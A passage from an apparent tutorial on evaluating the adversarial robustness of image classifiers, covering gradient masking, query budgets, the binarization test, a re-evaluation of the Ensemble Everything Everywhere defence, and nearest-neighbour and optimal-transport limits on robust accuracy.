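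Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. The defence sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image, so PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network. At 16/255, however, PGD eventually reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy, so the defence had slowed the attack without making the network more robust. The defence's designers acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so the refutation strictly applies only to the released ones.

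### Randomised models and persistent attackers

Averaging over random draws (EoT) can work even when there are too many possible draws to try them all. Carlini and colleagues note that an image that fools the model on a moderate number of draws often fools it on new ones too. They advise evaluators to first fix the randomness to a single draw. If the attack fails on that draw, it probably contains a mistake. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and track how the success rate falls.

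Lucas and colleagues tested whether random defences need to be random by fixing their randomness. One of these defences, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. Under the APGD attack from AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise for every run and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the fully random version. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising step, which is deterministic. The 21-point gap is still large, and it could also mean that changing the noise between runs made the gradients less useful to the attack.

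Randomness creates a weakness of its own, because an attacker can submit the same image again and again until one draw goes wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model mislabels the image on one try. If the tries are independent, the model answers correctly $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Error rate per try | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
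|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker only has to see the label, not gradients or scores.

A single test run can't show how accurate a model is under repeated attacks. Suppose two models both classify 90% of the attacked images correctly in one run. The first is deterministic and always fails on the same 10%, while the second has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it is given any image. If each image is tried 20 times and one failure counts as a successful attack, the first model still has 90% accuracy, but the second is expected to have $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

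Lucas and colleagues showed the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the network and grouped the answers into votes of various sizes. At every size, including the original defence's 100 copies, repeated tries lowered the accuracy below that of a version that always used the same noise. However, fixing the noise removes randomised smoothing's mathematical guarantee of robustness.

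The Nag Factor matters only if an attacker can easily resubmit an image and needs just one success. When both are true, a randomised model's robust accuracy means little unless the paper also states how many tries the attacker had.

### Query limits in the threat model

A white-box attacker who computes 40,000 gradients on a private copy of the model sends no queries to the deployed system. A black-box attacker usually has to query the system itself, and its owner may limit queries or charge for them. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, lists rate limits, cost and the risk of arousing suspicion as reasons such an attacker may have few queries. However, a black-box attacker can make unlimited queries if the model runs on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters.

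A query limit belongs in the threat model of a black-box claim. Cutting a white-box attack to 20 steps does not simulate such a limit, because the attacker still has access to every model parameter.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as the two ends of a scale set by the number of queries. It defines query complexity as the fewest queries an attacker needs to cause, with 99% probability, at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm but not the training data. For a simple two-dimensional problem, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier grows at least in proportion to the size of its training set. A model might thus resist attackers who can make only a few queries,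 even though it has many adversarial examples. Robust accuracy does not measure this resistance, which would be useful for security.

The number of queries that a black-box attack needs also depends on whether the system returns scores or only labels. Square Attack uses the scores, which show whether a random change brought the image closer to an error even if the label stayed the same. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image, but Pan and colleagues found that it used about 3,870 on average on two robust CIFAR-10 models, since it stops early when it succeeds. A label-only attack gets no information from a change that leaves the label the same. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original. Carlini and colleagues say that label-only attacks need many more queries than white-box ones, and that budgets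 above 100,000 are not unusual for black-box attacks in general.

### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

A new attack may look better than an old one only because it ran longer. Giving both the same number of steps does not solve this, since one attack may use two passes per step while another restarts several times or tunes its own settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted passes through the model and stopped every attack after a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and kept the best adversarial example each one found during its run, because many programs return only the last.

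Each attack was scored by how close it came, over the whole range of perturbation sizes, to the best result of all the attacks combined. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%, while the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several.

Different implementations of the same attack varied widely. APGD scored 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues found that the library version makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the query budget before the attack had searched the smaller perturbations. Restarts help when there are queries to spare, but under a tight limit they can take queries from a search that has not yet converged.

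### Cheaper alternatives to AutoAttack

FAB and Square Attack use most of AutoAttack's queries but often add nothing on conventional robust models. On the WideResNet-28-10 that Melis and colleagues tested, these two attacks raised the average number of passes from 1,440 to 6,683 and left the success rate at 32.2%. Results were similar for two other conventional models. On a fourth model, which masks its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator usually does not know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, so leaving out Square Attack to save queries can make the defence look more robust than it is.

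Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get more out of each query by starting an untargeted APGD run with the cross-entropy loss, which gives strong gradients early on, and then switching to the DLR loss. With a few extra steps to stabilise the switch, the attack lowered their WideResNet-28-10's accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds. Targeted APGD lowered it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds.

Pan and colleagues' constraint relaxation attack works in periods of 30 steps. In the first 10 steps of each period, it may exceed the perturbation bound by the current step size. It then returns to the original bound, and the step size halves from one period to the next. Only images within the bound count as successes. The attack makes five runs, but from the second run onwards it continues only with images that are already close to being misclassified, which keeps the average number of queries low.

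The table shows Pan and colleagues' results for the WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists at 67.31%.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average forward passes | Average backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 73.73% | 3,862 | 0 |
| FAB alone | 67.81% | 1,292 | 636 |
| APGD with the DLR loss alone | 67.35% | 646 | 639 |
| Complete AutoAttack | 67.31% | 5,338 | 1,322 |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.21% | 118 | 72 |

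The new attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 robust models from RobustBench, including 54 of 60 for CIFAR-10. Most of the improvements are small. On the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network, for example, accuracy was 73.59% under the new attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, and without the temporary relaxation the new attack only matched AutoAttack.

On another network, constraint relaxation with about a hundred queries broke 18 images that had survived AutoAttack. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them, so the extra errors do not come from luck alone.

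These savings apply to models whose gradients are informative. Both faster attacks depend on gradients throughout, so neither can replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking. Even the complete AutoAttack can be too weak for an unusual design. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that gradient masking had inflated that defence's AutoAttack result.

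### Equal effort for both models

Evaluators should compare attacks at the same number of queries, but using the same number to compare two defences can be unfair. Suppose a paper compares a new randomised model with a deterministic baseline and allows 1,000 queries per image for each. PGD can take 1,000 steps on the baseline, but only ten on the randomised model if it needs 100 gradient samples per step. The attack may then miss many more errors on the new model, which would look like a gain in robustness.

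Adversarial logit pairing raises the same difficulty without any randomness. PGD needed more steps on the defended network than on the undefended one, so capping both at 20 steps favoured the defence. A fair comparison gives each model enough steps, restarts, targets and gradient samples for its accuracy to level off. If one model needs 40,000 queries and the other 1,000, the evaluator should use 40,000 on the first, and should also try more than 1,000 on the second to confirm that its accuracy does not fall further.

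## How can an evaluator tell whether the attack works?

An attack may stop improving and still miss adversarial examples that exist, so evaluators also have to test the attack itself. The quickest tests compare two attacks whose results must fall in a known order if both work.

### Results that must come in a known order

PGD with many steps should find at least as many errors as FGSM, the single-step version. One PGD step of size $\varepsilon$ can reproduce FGSM, so if PGD with many steps does worse, its settings are poor, its code contains a mistake or the gradient is too erratic to follow. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step for a single image. The loss should rise in most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

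White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and do what a black-box attacker does. If Square Attack breaks images that PGD could not, the model is probably masking its gradients. If Square Attack breaks no additional images, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, since a defence can obstruct black-box attacks too. For example, a model that rounds its scores hides the small changes that Square Attack relies on, so Carlini and colleagues recommend adding an attack that needs only the label. They also warn that most gradient-free attacks fail against randomised models.

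Random search is the crudest black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples for each. The search starts far from the original image and moves closer every time it finds an error. It rarely finds errors within a small bound, so its failure is little evidence that the model is robust. But if it finds an error where PGD found none, the PGD attack needs fixing.

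Raising the perturbation bound should never raise accuracy under attack, because every adversarial example within radius 8/255 of an image is also within radius 12/255. If a model's measured accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and 55% at 12/255, the attack at the larger bound has missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images, even though it found them at the smaller bound.

With no bound on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. With a bound of 128/255, the attacker can still turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier must give all these grey images one label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Testing with large bounds exposed the gradient masking in Adversarial Interpolation but not in Feature Scatter. The test can miss masking because a model's gradients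 may mislead an attack near the original image but be useful further away.

Evaluators can also remove the defence and attack the remaining model. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is blocking it.

Passing a test is only weak evidence that the attack works, although failing one shows that something is wrong. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy them all.

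### Combining attacks image by image

Comparing average accuracies can hide a failed test. For example, an evaluator might run two attacks on four images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | 50% |
| Square Attack | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | 50% |
| Either attack | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | 25% |

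Images 1, 2 and 3 each have a known adversarial example, so the robust accuracy on these four images is at most 25%. A paper that reported the lower of the two averages would give 50%. In symbols, with $a(x_i)$ as the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$, the evaluator should report the left side of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_a\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]\ \le\ \min_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i].$$

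The left side takes the strongest attack for each image, while the right side takes the single attack with the lowest average. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often close in practice. The per-image figure lets an evaluator rank two models when one does better against PGD and the other against Square Attack.

Square Attack also found an error on image 3 that PGD missed, so PGD may have a weakness even though the averages are equal and show no sign of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether such images have something in common.

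If the model is randomised, the evaluator should also rerun it with fresh randomness on the images that fooled it, because each extra attack gives the model another chance to err by bad luck.

### Planting an adversarial example

Two attacks can fail on the same images, and then comparing them reveals nothing. An evaluator can avoid this by running the attack on a model that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model out of the defence itself. Their binarization test replaces only the last layer, so anything that masks the gradients in earlier layers stays in place. For each test image, the evaluator takes these steps:

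1. Draw 999 random points inside the ball around the image, and one point at a corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved by the full $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the original image and all these points through the network up to the last layer, and record the outputs, called features.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes. It must label the original image and the 999 inner points "inner", and the corner point "corner". If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
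4. Move the boundary between the two classes close to the corner point, so that random points rarely cross it. Rescale the new scores to the range of the old ones, so that an attack that saturation would stop on the original model also stops here.
5. Run the original attack from the original image, with the settings from the paper. It succeeds if it finds any point in the ball that the new classifier labels "corner".
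6. Let a random search try a similar number of points.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has missed at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence. They scored each attack by the share of images on which it succeeded and set the pass mark at 0.95.

The random search in step 6 measures how hard the test is. If the search succeeds about as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack works. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack almost always succeeds. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate at any setting fails the test.

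Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored only 0.04. The evaluation code had left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode. The running statistics these layers use to rescale the network's internal values were therefore not frozen, and the model behaved differently during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

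The other was a detector, which rejects inputs that look suspicious. An attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack twice. In the regular version of the test, the planted example is one the detector accepts. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector cannot reliably do both, and this one scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

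### What passing does not prove

Two of the 13 evaluations passed the binarization test although they were flawed. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the model had predicted rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the error on images the model had already misclassified. The test cannot detect this mistake because its new classifier labels every original image correctly. The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter. Random search already succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make it harder.

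The binarization test can also remove the part of a defence that misleads the attack. DUCAT misleads AutoAttack with ten dummy classes, but the test would replace all twenty classes with two. AutoAttack could then pass the test and still overestimate DUCAT's robustness. Defences that do not end in an ordinary linear layer need their own version of the test, which may be impossible to build for some designs.

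The errors an attack finds are real even if the attack gets a failing score. A low score only suggests that a stronger attack would find more. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below 0.95.

### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

One defence shows how several of these checks work together. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) aims to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. The defence makes four versions of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, then resizes them to the original size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The small, constant movements of the human eye inspired this step.

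The defence then uses a small linear classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers to get a prediction from that layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that attacking an ordinary network's output changes the predictions of the last few layers but leaves most earlier ones largely intact. For example, after an attack changes the output from "dog" to "car", most intermediate layers still predict "dog".

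CrossMax combines these predictions so that one fooled layer cannot override the rest. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it finds the highest value across the layers and subtracts it from every layer's value for that class. Finally, it takes the third-highest value across the layers for each class and picks the class where this value is highest. The next example has only three layers, so it uses the second-highest value instead.

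| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Layer C, under attack | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean of the three layers | 3.3 | 8.0 | −0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Layer C's score of 20 makes the mean favour "cat", but CrossMax still gives "dog". The example shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. Raising layer C's "cat" score from 20 to 30 changes none of the three results, so the gradient for that score is zero. The results depend on only a few scores at a time, and a small change to the image can abruptly change which scores those are.

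On CIFAR-10, the best model without adversarial training combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 90.20% clean accuracy and about 72% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. A short course of adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to about 78%, compared with 73.71% for the leaderboard's best model.

These figures come from 128 test images and a suite of two gradient-based attacks. They also appear to count attacked images that the model classified correctly on a second pass. In the same tables, accuracy after both attacks is lower, at 68.75% without adversarial training and 72.65% with it, and neither figure beats the leaderboard.

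### Recognisable images as evidence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also cited the appearance of attacks on their model as evidence of its robustness. They started from a plain grey image and followed the model's gradients towards a chosen class for 400 steps. This often produced a recognisable picture of that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced noise. When they pushed a picture of a pear towards "apple", the attack added an edge through the pear that made it look like two apples. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust.

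If an attack can follow the gradients all the way to a recognisable cat, gradient masking seems unlikely. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, call this perhaps the most convincing evidence for the defence. Many robust models also have gradients that people can interpret, but a model with interpretable gradients may have almost no robustness.

The pictures show little about perturbations within the usual bound of 8/255. The attack on the pear could change pixel values by up to 128/255, 16 times that bound, and the attack on the grey image did not have to stay close to any original. Gradients that are useful for such large changes may still be useless within 8/255.

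Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable images from standard pretrained classifiers and from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They added noise and small shifts during the search and built up the change at several resolutions. When they attacked CLIP without these techniques, the resulting images looked like noise. The defence also uses noise, shifts and several resolutions, so these could explain its recognisable images whether or not it is robust.

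### From 61.8% to 11.3%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence on CIFAR-10 using its designers' published code, because the designers had not released the larger models behind their best results. They then applied the binarization test to the original evaluation, whose attack found a planted adversarial example in only 60% of cases. This gave them good reason to distrust the claimed robustness before they had built a better attack.

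They also plotted the loss around an image along two perpendicular directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The surface was full of tall spikes. Fixing the randomness made it much smoother but left a local minimum where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many random draws smoothed out the large spikes but left small ones. Randomness therefore caused much, but not all, of the masking.

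The attack that followed used only known techniques. The table shows the results from the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Each step listed below PGD was added to the steps before it.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | −27.1 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | −7.8 |
| Transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | −21.4 |
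| EoT | 27.5% | −5.1 |
| Further changes | 11.3% | −16.2 |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the defence's random noise.

Among the changes to the attack, transfer lowered accuracy the most. The attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, which lets every layer contribute to the gradient. They then found adversarial examples for this modified model and tried them on the full defence. Many of them worked, so there were adversarial examples within the bound that CrossMax had kept the attack from finding. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the changes were added, and EoT might have accounted for more if it had come first.

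Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images and averaged the results over ten runs. This small sample gives the final figure a standard error of about three percentage points, which is far too small to explain a fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

### The evaluators' own error

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported a final accuracy of 4%. After EoT, Zhang and colleagues ran a few more PGD steps on the transferred images against the full defence, which lowered accuracy to 19.8%. Repeating this stage several times lowered accuracy to 3.5%, which rounds to 4%. The repetition also allowed the changes to the images to grow beyond the bound.

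Fort traced the cause in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). Within each round, PGD correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round started from the altered image of the previous round and treated it as the original. If $x^{(n)}$ is the image after $n$ rounds, the code enforced only

$$\|x^{(n)}-x^{(n-1)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{which allows}\qquad \|x^{(n)}-x^{(0)}\|_\infty\le n\varepsilon.$$

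When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default setting of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any image plain grey.

Fort found the error in December 2024. He had tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and got inconsistent results, so he examined the attackers' private code. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with him by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The results up to 27.5% are the same in both versions, so the error did not affect the evidence that CrossMax masks gradients.

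Fort still maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness. He measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using a stronger model that drew on all 54 layers of the network and an adaptive attack that kept to the bound. He calls this result preliminary. It is far above the near-zero accuracy in the first version of the re-evaluation, but well below the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan originally claimed for their best model without adversarial training. The leading model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 42.67% at the time.

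He also argues that some successful attacks on his model should not count as errors, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the attacker's class, labelling a picture of a house "road" and a picture of the sea "mountain". If a change within 8/255 alters what an image shows, it is wrong to assume, as evaluators usually do, that the image's true label stays the same. But two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens.

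An attack that exceeds its bound can be detected from the images it produces, so the corrected version saves them and checks them with a separate script. The script can confirm that no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255 or left the valid range, then run the unmodified defence on the images and count the errors. It must load the original images directly from the dataset, because comparing each image with the starting point of the last round would show a change of at most 8/255 and miss the mistake.

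## What can a nearest-neighbour attack on the test set show?

The binarization test plants an adversarial example for the attack to find. Planting one is sometimes unnecessary, because the dataset already contains images that the model labels differently. A nearest-neighbour attack starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, such as a picture of a dog, and looks for the closest dataset image that the model labels differently. This neighbour usually belongs to another class. The attack needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

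### Three versions of the attack

The simplest version replaces the dog with its neighbour, and succeeds if the neighbour lies within the perturbation bound. A second version moves each pixel value towards the neighbour's by at most $\varepsilon$ and checks the model's label. A third starts from the neighbour. It uses a binary search along the straight line between the two images to find a point where the label changes, then uses a label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack to search for a misclassified image closer to the dog.

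```
given: model f, bound eps, image x with correct label y, f(x) = y
pool:  all dataset images p with f(p) != y
p = the image in the pool with the smallest distance to x

REPLACE    success if distance(x, p) <= eps

CLIP       x1 = each value of p, limited to [x - eps, x + eps]
           success if f(x1) != y

BOUNDARY   low = 0, high = 1
           repeat 10 times:
               t = (low + high) / 2
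               if f(x + t * (p - x)) != y:  high = t
               otherwise:                   low = t
           x2 = label_only_attack(f, x, y, start = x + high * (p - x))
           success if f(x2) != y and distance(x, x2) <= eps
```

The next table shows the clipped version applied to the three grey pixels from the PGD example, again with a bound of 8 and all values in units of 1/255.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
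|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 2 |
| Neighbour's value | 60 | 205 | 90 |
| Difference | −60 | +5 | +88 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 10 |
| After clipping | 112 | 205 | 10 |
| On the straight line, at the same bound | 114.5 | 200.5 | 10 |

The L-infinity distance to the neighbour is 88 levels, so replacing the image with its neighbour would exceed the bound of eight. Clipping moves every pixel as close to the neighbour as the bound allows. Moving the image in a straight line towards the neighbour changes the pixels less, because the movement has to stop once pixel 3, which has the largest difference, has changed by eight levels. At that point the other two pixels have moved less than they could.

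The distances between images do not depend on the model, so an evaluator can compute them once and reuse them. The model only has to label each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images once, compared with up to 200,000 queries for PGD-20 on the test set.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts from the closest dataset image that the model classifies differently, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The attack runs a binary search of up to ten steps to find the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original image. Unlike the Boundary Attack, it uses gradients for this last stage, but only near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect them to be most reliable. With an L-infinity bound, the attack lowered an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to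 37.0%, compared with 51.0% for PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a bound of 0.03, the two attacks lowered accuracy to 57.0% and 57.1%. These comparisons cover the whole attack, so they do not show how much the starting point contributes.

An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier has a different purpose from a nearest-neighbour attack on the test set. The classifier labels an image by a vote among the closest training images, and the attacker tries to change the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a gradient attack for these classifiers and compared it with simpler attacks that move an image in a straight line towards another class. One of these, the mean attack, moves it towards the average of the nearest other class and works on any classifier. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the mean attack cut a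 nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 95.74% to 5.89%, and its successful changes had an average L2 size of 8.61. The gradient attack cut accuracy to 9.89%, with an average size of 6.57. Attacks that move images straight towards other images can therefore find errors, but may greatly overstate how large a change the attacker needs.

### An upper limit on the smallest change

Let $\rho(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give $x$ a label other than the correct label $y$:

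$$\rho(x)=\min\{\|x'-x\| : x'\in[0,1]^d,\ f(x')\ne y\}.$$

If the model gives the neighbour $p$ another label, then $p$ is one of the points $x'$ in this set. The minimum cannot exceed the distance to any of them, so

$$\rho(x)\le\|p-x\|.$$

The argument uses no gradients and holds for any deterministic model and distance measure. Suppose FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, reports 70/255 for an image whose neighbour is 60/255 away. FAB has then missed a closer adversarial example, the neighbour itself.

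For an attack with a fixed bound, the evaluator can turn the distances into a limit on robust accuracy. With $d_i$ as the distance from test image $x_i$ to its neighbour,

$$R(\varepsilon)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ d_i>\varepsilon].$$

A measured accuracy above the right-hand side means that the attack has failed.

The model may correctly classify the neighbour as a cat, but robust accuracy still counts this as an error. If replacing a test image with its neighbour succeeds within the bound, the bound may therefore be too large for the task, which is a problem with the threat model rather than the classifier.

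Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9. If a model labels most of those neighbours correctly, a defence paper that reports a median adversarial change above 9 for that model must be wrong.

Even a poor attack can stay below this limit. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues measured a median L2 change of 3.24 with a widely used older attack and 1.15 with their own. The older attack overstated the necessary change almost threefold, but its result was still far below 9.

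### Two images that cannot both be robust

The limit above depends on how a particular model labels the neighbour. A related argument applies to every deterministic classifier. Take two images $x$ and $x'$ with different correct labels, at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and let $m=(x+x')/2$ be their midpoint. Then

$$\|m-x\|=\|m-x'\|=\tfrac12\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The midpoint is a valid image because each of its values lies between two valid values. It is in both balls, and the classifier can give it only one label. That label is wrong for at least one of the two images, so at least one of them does not count towards robust accuracy. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable.

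A randomised classifier can return either label at the midpoint, but the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so its robust accuracy averaged over the pair is at most 50%.

If all differently labelled images in a set are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest image in the set is perfectly robust on those images. A point within $\varepsilon$ of an image $x$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every image with another label, so it receives the label of $x$. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a version of this for whole data distributions, and argue from it that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. But the classifier in the proof needs the labels of the test images, and one built only from the training images may be robust and still inaccurate.

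### The ceiling for a whole test set

An evaluator can draw a conflict graph to find the highest robust accuracy any classifier could reach. Each test image is a point, and a line joins two images if they have different labels and are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A deterministic classifier cannot be robust on both images joined by a line.

The table gives the L-infinity distances between five images in units of 1/255. With a bound of 8, two differently labelled images conflict if they are at most 16 units apart. Conflicts are in bold.

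| | Cat 2 | Truck 3 | Dog 4 | Cat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | **12** | **15** | 14 | 25 |
| Cat 2 | | **9** | 20 | 30 |
| Truck 3 | | | 22 | 28 |
| Dog 4 | | | | **16** |

Images 1 and 4 are close together but are both labelled "dog", so they do not conflict. A classifier can be robust on at most one of images 1, 2 and 3, and on at most one of images 4 and 5. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most two out of five, or 40%, although its clean accuracy could be 100%. A classifier that always answers "dog" achieves 40% robust accuracy.

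In general, if $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of images without a conflict,

$$R\le\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

A classifier that reaches this limit always exists. The balls around the chosen images overlap only when the images have the same label, so a classifier can give every point in each ball the right label.

Finding $\alpha$ can take a very long time for a large graph. A quicker method is to pair off conflicting images so that no image is in two pairs. A classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so $k$ pairs give a ceiling of $1-k/n$. In the example, images 1 and 2 can form one pair and images 4 and 5 another, which gives a ceiling of 60%. This is correct but looser than 40%, because truck 3 is in neither pair.

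With only two classes, the largest possible number of pairs within $2\varepsilon$ gives the exact ceiling on robust accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues compute it by optimal transport, matching the images of one class to those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the classes are equally common and $c$ is the fraction of pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart in the best matching, every classifier has an error rate under attack of at least $(1-c)/2$. When every pair is within $2\varepsilon$, $c=0$ and the best possible robust accuracy is 50%.

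Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more classes and to randomised classifiers. Let $q_i$ be the lowest probability, over the ball around image $i$, that the classifier gives the correct label. The ceiling is then the solution of a linear program:

$$\max_q\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i\in S}q_i\le1,$$

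with one constraint for every set $S$ of images whose labels all differ and whose balls share a point. At the shared point, the probabilities of the different labels cannot add up to more than 1.

Randomness helps when three balls overlap in pairs but have no point in common. If the three images are equally common, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels in each overlap is right half the time on every image, whereas a deterministic classifier could be robust on only one of the three. L2 balls can overlap in this way, but L-infinity balls can't, because their allowed values for each pixel form an interval, and intervals that overlap in pairs always share a value. The 40% ceiling in the example therefore holds for randomised classifiers too.

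The number of possible sets grows very fast with the number of classes. Dai and colleagues found that a program that includes only the smaller sets runs much faster and comes close to the exact ceiling at the bounds used in practice. Adversarially trained networks fell short of the ceiling, by much more with many classes than with two.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between differently labelled images in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half this distance for pairs of training images, which is the smallest bound at which two of them can conflict.

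| Dataset | Bound used for comparison | Closest training images | Closest test and training image | Conflicts start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
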